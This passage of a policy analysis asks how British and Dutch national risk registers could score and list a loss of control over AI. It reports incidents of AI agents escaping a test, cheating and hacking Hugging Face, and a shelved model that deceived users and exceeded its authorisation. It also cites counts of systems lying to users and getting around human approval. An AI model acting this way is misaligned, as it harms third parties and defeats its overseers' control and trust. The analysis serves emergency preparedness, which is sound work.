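The British score also depends on whether officials treat a loss of control as an accident or an attack, because the register assesses the two over different periods. If the chance of a loss of control over five years is *p* and the yearly risk stays constant, the chance over *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/5).

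For a 10% chance over five years, this gives 2.1% in any one year and 4.1% over two years. For a 20% chance, it gives 4.4% and 8.5%. The two-year figures fall on either side of the 5% line between British classes 3 and 4, which corresponds to a five-year chance of about 12%.

Suppose a misaligned system escapes from a company that was trying to control it. Because the escape was unintended, officials would presumably treat it as an accident, use the five-year window and give it a likelihood score of 4. If a hostile group released the same system on purpose, the damage might be identical, but the release would count as an attack and have a two-year window. Its likelihood score could then be 3, even if it was just as likely as the escape in any given year.

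The UK government says it uses one scale so that people can compare malicious and non-malicious risks like for like. The different time windows for the two types of risk make that comparison slightly less reliable for every risk in the register. The problem is worse for loss of control because officials might not know at first whether an event was malicious.

The assumption of a constant danger is also doubtful for AI, because the danger could grow each year as systems become more capable, or shrink as safety methods improve. If the yearly rate doubled each year, the same five-year chance of 10 to 20% would mean only about 1 to 2% over the first two years, but about 5 to 11% in the fifth year if the event had not already happened. A two-year window would then make the danger look small until shortly before it became large.

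Dutch analysts would avoid this problem because they assess every risk over five years. They would put a chance of 10 to 20% in class D, "likely", which covers 5 to 50%.

### Likelihood in words

Dutch experts can choose a class by its description as well as by its percentage. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid describes class D as a scenario that experts find very imaginable, with some indications that it will happen. In class C (0.5 to 5%), experts can imagine the scenario but see no concrete indications of it.

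An expert who accepted the Australian figure but saw no such indications would place the risk in class D by the number but in class C, where the chance is at most 5%, by the description. An event that gives no warning therefore cannot score above 5% based on its description, however dangerous the underlying conditions are.

Experts could count the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 as an indication, but they would still have to decide whether it points towards a national disaster or only towards more incidents of the same size. A lack of warning signs is also weaker evidence that no disaster is coming for AI than for floods, because people can measure a rising river, whereas a misaligned system might behave well until it had an opportunity to do otherwise.

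Experts who judge an event's probability by how easily they can imagine it may underrate it because nothing like it has happened, or overrate it because they have seen it in films. Rogue AI is both unprecedented and familiar from fiction, so it is hard to guess which bias would be stronger.

British officials start from percentages but attach terms from intelligence work to them, which can obscure how likely a risk is. "Remote chance" covers 0 to 5%, which includes the three lowest classes on the register's scale. "Highly unlikely" covers 5 to 25%, the second-highest class. A minister who hears that a loss of control is "highly unlikely" might not realise that the chance could be nearly one in four.

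*Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, gives three reasons why the probabilities of extreme dangers are hard to estimate: some events are extremely rare, some are entirely new, and some involve several interacting risks. For new dangers, researchers must often rely mainly on experts' subjective judgement. Loss of control is a new danger, and it could also involve interacting risks because of the number of systems and organisations involved.

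Estimates for familiar hazards can be unreliable too. In a March 2023 paper on national risk assessments in *Risk Analysis*, Boyd and Wilson give the example of a severe solar storm in Switzerland's assessment. The Swiss put the yearly chance at 1 in 80 in 2015 and at 1 in 1,700 in 2020, after a new mathematical analysis. This lowered the estimated chance of a storm within a five-year period from about 6% to 0.3%, which would move it from class 4 to class 2 on the British scale. Later evidence from tree rings suggests that large storms may be more common after all.

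The solar storm example shows that officials already publish scores that a single new study can move by two classes, though it doesn't make the Australian estimate any more reliable. British assessors also rate their confidence in each score, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the score and outside events that could change the score, so they could give a low confidence rating to a score for loss of control.

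### The top of the impact scale

The highest British class for deaths begins just above 1,000 and the highest Dutch one at 10,000, so a loss of control that killed 20,000 people would get the same score for deaths as one that caused human extinction. At the current spacing, British officials would need about six more classes, and Dutch analysts about three, to separate outcomes up to the death of a country's whole population.

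The coronavirus pandemic went far beyond the end of the British register's scale. Lord Arbuthnot, opening a debate in the House of Lords (2023), recalled being told that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. By the time of the debate, about 211,000 people had died. On the register's scale, 100 deaths is class 3 and 211,000 is class 5, so an error of more than 2,000-fold would appear as a difference of two classes.

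In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Sam Hilton told a House of Lords committee that the capped five-point scales and the use of reasonable worst-case scenarios played down high-impact risks. He based his evidence on interviews with 12 civil servants and a study of how well the UK had prepared for Covid-19. He thought the UK had prepared for influenza but not for other new diseases, which officials saw as less of a risk, because it paid too little attention to uncertain and emerging risks.

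Other countries have the same problem. According to Boyd and Wilson, Kevin Kohler's study of nine national assessments found that only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top classes roughly high enough for Covid-19. Even these could not distinguish Covid-19 from a worse pandemic. Boyd and Wilson tried the Swiss method in a workshop on how a nuclear war would affect a country not fighting in it, and found the top classes "seriously inadequate".

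The cap is defensible for emergency response, because planners may need to know only that an event is in the top class. In an emergency with 20,000 deaths, they would already be using every hospital bed and mortuary they could find, and nobody can write a response plan for extinction.

The argument is much weaker for prevention. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid suggests that governments should try to minimise the chance of the dangers with the greatest impact, while also asking whether the extra safety is worth the cost. A government can't answer that question using a scale that puts a serious flood and the end of the country in the same class.

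Boyd and Wilson would drop the matrix and rank risks by expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the damage. In their example, three invented risks sit close together in the top corner of a matrix, although the expected deaths from one are 20 times those from another.

Ranking risks by expected harm would remove the cap and make extreme AI scenarios look far more important. An event with a 5% chance of killing 1,000 people has an expected death toll of 50. An event with a 0.08% chance of killing a tenth of Britain's roughly 70 million people has an expected toll of about 5,600. But the second figure depends almost entirely on the least reliable number in the calculation, a tiny probability that nobody can check. If the true chance were a thousand times lower, the expected toll would be less than six.

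### The official reviews and the replies

The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee examined the British system in its 2021 report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. The committee's announcement, published by UK Parliament as *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, called the system "deficient and too inflexible" for the most serious risks. It criticised the government's approach as centralised and opaque, and said the country must get better at anticipating scenarios it has never experienced.

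UK ministers replied politely in the *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), agreeing with "the spirit" of the report. Ten months later, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, answering for the government in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), called the report "of the highest quality".

The UK government responded in the 2023 register, saying it had carried out the most substantial review of the classified assessment since the assessment began, drawing on the Lords inquiry and the Royal Academy of Engineering's advice. It removed chronic risks, extended the window for accidents to five years, added a measure of the government's own ability to deliver services, and updated other measures, such as disruption to education. In 2025 it reported that outside experts had examined the classified assessments.

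These changes answer part of the criticism. Outside experts make the process less closed, and the new measure could record some of the harm if a runaway AI system disabled government computers. But the government kept the basic method, and in 2025 the top class for deaths still began just above 1,000. The longer window helps with loss of control, but it applies only if officials decide the event is not an attack.

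### One scenario for many outcomes

A loss of control could range from a week of failed hospital computers to the end of human civilisation. A reasonable worst case leaves out highly unlikely variations, so the most extreme outcomes are never scored.

Forecasts for different levels of harm show how much this choice affects the score. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow, and at 1% if AI comes to match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then. The lower estimate falls in British class 1 and Dutch class B, and the higher one is on the border between British classes 2 and 3 and in Dutch class C. The Australian figure, for a much milder event, falls in British class 4 and Dutch class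 D.

All these estimates could be right, because they describe different events. A register with a single entry for loss of control would have to choose one of these events to score, and readers might take that score as the government's view of loss of control as a whole.

Boyd and Wilson tested how much such choices affect a ranking. They ranked six invented risks by expected deaths while varying the severity of the scenario, the time horizon (one year or 50), the discount on future harm, and the rule for deciding between risks. The order changed in seven of eight analyses. They argue that governments should agree on these assumptions openly, with help from the public, before calculating scores. They also examined five national assessments and found that none seemed to include many risks of global catastrophe, so officials usually choose the milder scenarios.

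British officials could partly fix this by writing more than one scenario for loss of control. They already do this when a risk's impacts or the planning for it would differ substantially, as with coastal, river and surface water floods. One scenario could cover runaway agents that disrupt hospitals and phone networks for a week before engineers stop them. Another could cover a system that nobody can stop for months, with power and water failures and more than 1,000 deaths. The first would probably score higher for likelihood and the second for impact, and a hospital could prepare for each differently. The matrix would still be of little use for a permanent loss of control over most of society. Officials might exclude that scenario as too unlikely, and if they included it, it would get the same impact score as the second.

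## Whether loss of control should be listed as an acute risk

The case for listing a loss of control over AI as an acute risk has three premises:

1. A national risk register should include events that could need a national emergency response.
2. A loss of control over AI could be an event of that kind.
3. It is likely enough to pass the register's threshold.

In its 2023 response to the British register, the think tank CLTR put AI first in a list of ten areas to improve, because AI was missing from the acute risks. Its examples did not include loss of control, so the response is an argument for covering AI emergencies in general. By September 2025, CLTR had gone much further. Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a CLTR report that proposed regular tests of the country's readiness for AI incidents and legal powers to direct AI companies during an incident. CLTR argued that the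 Covid-19 pandemic had shown why governments should prepare for unlikely events that would do great harm.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study commissioned by the British government, treats loss of control as a type of emergency. It defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. It then examines how to detect such an incident, when to escalate it and how to contain it.

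The main source on likelihood is the Good Ancestors survey, in which the median expert gave a 10 to 20% chance over five years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make this a national security priority. This is a judgement about how much risk a government should accept, not evidence that the chance is 5%.

### Existing plans for cyberattacks and blackouts

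People disagree about whether loss of control over AI needs a separate entry in a risk register. If an AI system that was out of control cut off a hospital's power, the hospital would start its generators just as it would after a storm. Loss of control might therefore fail the British test of whether a new risk has unique consequences.

The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 gives this objection some support, because ordinary cyber defence worked. OpenAI's agents broke into the company while trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face's security staff did not know at first what had attacked them. According to OpenAI (2026), they detected and stopped the activity on their own systems, and had already begun to contain it when OpenAI's staff got in touch.

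However, Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems, so OpenAI had to deal with the models themselves. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. In a national emergency, officials might lose time looking for a human attacker who did not exist.

Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential but think they may not be enough. Containment may fail if an AI system gains control of a lot of computing power or other resources before anyone notices. Grundy and Sadler worry in Open Forum that Australian officials would call in the wrong people, and that worry applies to Britain too.

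Officials may also fail to learn from an AI incident if they record it as something else. A document on the government's cyber bill, published by UK Parliament, points out that the criteria for reporting incidents cover the extent of disruption, the number of users affected, the duration and the area, but not whether an AI system was involved. If the same model later fails in the same way at another company, the pattern may go unnoticed. The document proposes adding AI involvement to the criteria and sending the relevant reports to the AI Security Institute, which could then warn other operators.

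The British register already has separate entries for some risks with similar effects. A cyberattack and a "digital resilience failure" can both take a hospital's computers offline, but the second may not involve an attacker. The objection that existing plans already cover the effects of losing control of an AI system is therefore a good one against an entry that only describes blackouts and broken computers. It is much weaker against an entry that covers how to find and stop an active system and how to decide when it is safe to reconnect. Such an entry would mostly help central government, cyber specialists and the companies that run data centres, and would probably not matter to a charity that runs an emergency shelter.

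### Gradual loss and the missing scenario

*An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's interview about its own report, says that people would lose control "gradually, and then suddenly", rather than overnight. If this is right, much of the danger is chronic, and an emergency plan would come into use too late to prevent the loss.

Many acute risks also build up gradually. A dam can weaken for years before it bursts, and planners still prepare for the burst while engineers try to prevent it. An acute entry for loss of control could likewise cover the sudden stage. But if people hand over decisions to AI bit by bit and no sudden stage ever comes, planners have no event to respond to, so the objection counts against any acute entry for that kind of loss, however well written.

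Another difficulty is the lack of agreement on what a loss of control would look like. Somani and colleagues found no common framework for analysing the risk, no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to it, and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, from Apollo Research, offers one way to narrow the subject. It distinguishes between "deviation", "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control, which range from a system that departs from what people want to one that nobody can bring back under control. An entry on the bounded kind would be most useful to planners, because a mere deviation would rarely need a national response and there might be little that emergency services could do after a strict loss of control.

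Lawmakers in the United States have at least set a threshold for serious AI incidents. Booth reports that under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, large AI companies must disclose an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. On the British scale, 51 deaths would score 3 out of 5, so this threshold is reasonable for a national register. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, objects that companies will report only the most "grievous" incidents under these laws. This is a good criticism of a reporting rule, because officials also need to hear about near misses, but a planning scenario should have a high threshold.

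In the British system, the department responsible for a risk writes its scenario, so the lack of an agreed scenario is a poor reason to reject the risk altogether. An entry called "loss of control over AI" should still be rejected if it doesn't describe what would happen.

### How strong is the evidence?

The numerical threshold for accidents, a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, is the easier part of the likelihood test. Loss of control would still meet it even if the experts in the Good Ancestors survey had overestimated the danger 2,000-fold.

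A far worse event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, also meets the minimum probability for listing. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's lower estimate works out at over ten times that minimum, although it includes disasters that people cause with AI on purpose.

A sceptic can reply that a wide margin means little if the numbers are guesses. Whatever a survey finds, officials can set a proposal aside because they lack the evidence to assess it. In January 2026 the House of Lords Library reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk. In July, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) listed the assessment of loss-of-control risk among its international research priorities, so scientists are still working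 out how to make the assessment that officials would need for a register.

There is more evidence now than in January, but some of it is weaker than it sounds. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a project called the Loss of Control Observatory recorded over 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June. The AI Security Institute funds the project. According to Eastern Eye, the project counts cases with clear evidence of scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) or related behaviour. Some involve fairly minor rule-breaking, while in others AI systems lied to users or got around requirements for human approval.

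The count could also rise because more people use AI agents, or because news stories encourage people to report what they see. Even 300 small incidents do not amount to a national emergency. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) warn in *Scheming in the wild* that laboratory tests may produce behaviour that never occurs in real use. The observatory's cases are still useful because they suggest that some of it does.

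The Hugging Face incident is better evidence of what AI systems can do. Booth reported that the agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet and carried out thousands of actions over a weekend. Some observers told him it was the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. But the immediate damage was limited, and Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, described the government as monitoring events, which is less than an emergency response.

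Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disputes that the agents went "rogue". He said that the agent did what OpenAI asked and simply cheated (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). This makes the incident less sinister but shouldn't reassure a planner much, since a system that cheats can also shut down a hospital. A better reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the incident is that OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left its usual safeguards off for the test. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about the models the public uses than about the tests companies run on their newest ones.

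### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its task and authorisation, or for how it reported its actions to users. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond a request without asking for further directions.

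This is good evidence that misalignment remains a problem in the most advanced models. OpenAI cancelled a product that was due within weeks, even though it had a commercial reason to play down the results. Bengio and colleagues think a loss of control would require three things, and the tests mainly concern one of them: propensity, meaning whether a system would use its abilities to undermine control.

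The tests are much weaker evidence of a coming national emergency. The published accounts do not describe the model escaping from its operators or resisting shutdown. IANS mentions that other OpenAI agents accessed American and Australian government websites in ways the company did not intend, but nothing links those incidents to this model. To cause a national emergency, an agent that exceeds its instructions would also need access to something important and the ability to keep going after people noticed. OpenAI's decision does not help anyone estimate how likely either is.

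The decision can also be seen as good news, because the company found the problem and acted on it. New models also do not always behave worse than the ones before them. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the earlier GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many warnings of serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident.

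This offers only limited reassurance, for two reasons. First, OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. Second, cancelling a release only keeps a model away from the public. The most capable model in the Hugging Face incident was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a dangerous system can cause harm outside the company without being released.

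The July hack and the shelved model make it hard to reject a bounded scenario for lack of evidence. The hack shows that AI agents can break out of a test and attack a real company, and the shelved model shows that a leading developer still struggles to keep its models within their instructions. The scale of harm remains a guess, so an official could reasonably give any score a low confidence rating. Neither event adds much to the case for scoring a permanent loss of control, and the lack of evidence is still a reason against scoring that scenario.

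### Four ways to list the risk

One option is to keep AI as a chronic risk, which was the British government's answer in February 2026, according to Parallel Parliament. This classification suits a gradual loss of control, and nobody has to defend a doubtful probability. It also has a long history, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* notes that the government's first National AI Strategy acknowledged the long-term risk from non-aligned AI.

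The same document quotes a complaint by the Lords committee that the classified assessment neglected risks that emerge slowly and risks that are unlikely to happen within two years. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* deals with the slow ones, but it is little help with an unlikely, sudden event because it has no emergency scenarios. Its AI entry also does not mention loss of control, so the government would have to rewrite the entry even if it kept the chronic label.

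**Adding AI to existing scenarios** is probably the quickest option, and it works well for misuse. Entries in the British register can already include variations, such as the milder and more severe versions of the river flood. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) describes a study in which the Alan Turing Institute's security centre warned that people use AI to spread falsehoods and incite violence after terrorist attacks. The centre wanted a dedicated strategy for this, but planners could also add AI-generated falsehoods to a terrorism scenario without changing anything else about the attack.

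Loss of control is harder to fit into an existing entry. A cyberattack with no human attacker does not fit a method that estimates likelihood from people's intentions and abilities. The entry on digital resilience failure fits better because an outage can be an accident. Officials could add a variation in which an AI system keeps causing new faults while engineers repair the old ones.

Officials could use the Dutch "wild card" category to describe a sudden loss of control without scoring it or claiming to know how likely it is. The 2023 edition of the British register set a precedent by including an attack on a NATO member without a score. An unscored entry would be the most honest way to list a permanent loss of control.

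If a register lists loss of control without a score, planners may assume they can ignore it. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests monitoring loss of control with "indications and warning", a method intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. An unscored entry could list the warning signs that should make officials more worried.

**The government could pair a chronic entry with an acute one.** The chronic entry would cover society's growing dependence on AI, and the acute one would cover a bounded incident. The government treats climate change and heatwaves this way. This option takes more work than the others, and officials would have to make clear who is responsible for what.

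China's emergency plan is a partial precedent for listing loss of control as an acute risk, though it assigns no score. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese national standards committee also issued an emergency guide for generative AI services in September 2025.

Listing loss of control as a pair of entries, one acute and one chronic, is the best of these options because a sudden incident and a gradual loss need different preparation. If officials still think the evidence is too thin, a variation on the outage scenario would be a sensible start, perhaps with an unscored description of the worst case. Listing loss of control only as a chronic risk is the hardest option to defend because it gives emergency planners no scenario to practise.

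### What a usable entry would contain

An acute entry should describe one bounded incident in enough detail for people to plan for it. It might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Definition | An AI system operates outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. This excludes a misbehaving chatbot, and malware that still does what its owner wants |
| Scenario | A system spreads beyond the computers it may use and disrupts hospitals and phone networks for about a week. At first, nobody knows whether a person is behind it |
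| Variations | A milder case that a company contains within two days, and a worse one that lasts for months |
| Trigger for a national response | The harm so far, what the system could reach next, and whether anyone can stop it |
| Responsibility | One lead department, with technical advice from the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Score | Likelihood and impact with a confidence rating, or a stated reason for leaving them out |
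| Review | At least once a year, and after any serious incident |

The entry should also assess vulnerability, which CLTR asked for in 2023 for all acute risks. CLTR wanted officials to examine how well existing safeguards work, what the response plans are, and how fast a risk would develop. This would be especially useful for AI because it doesn't depend on an agreed probability. Officials can find out how many hospitals rely on the same AI supplier and how long it would take to disconnect them, even if experts never agree on the chance of an incident.

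Planners also need early notice. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require AI companies to write a "national security case" for each advanced system before they deploy it. They would then have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering any event that weakened a claim in the case. This reporting threshold is much lower than the American one, so officials would hear about many more near misses. An internal prototype like the one in the Hugging Face incident might not count as deployed, so the rule should also cover internal testing.

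An entry in the register would not give the government new powers. According to Gevao, CLTR concluded in 2025 that the British government lacked the powers needed to intervene in an AI crisis. CLTR wanted ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to a model. A lead department that had to write a response plan would soon find out which of these powers it still lacked, and it could ask Parliament for them before an emergency.

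The public version should leave out any account of how a system might escape, because someone could copy the method. A hospital or phone company needs to know whom to call, which systems to disconnect and who will decide when to turn them back on, but it does not need the details of an escape.
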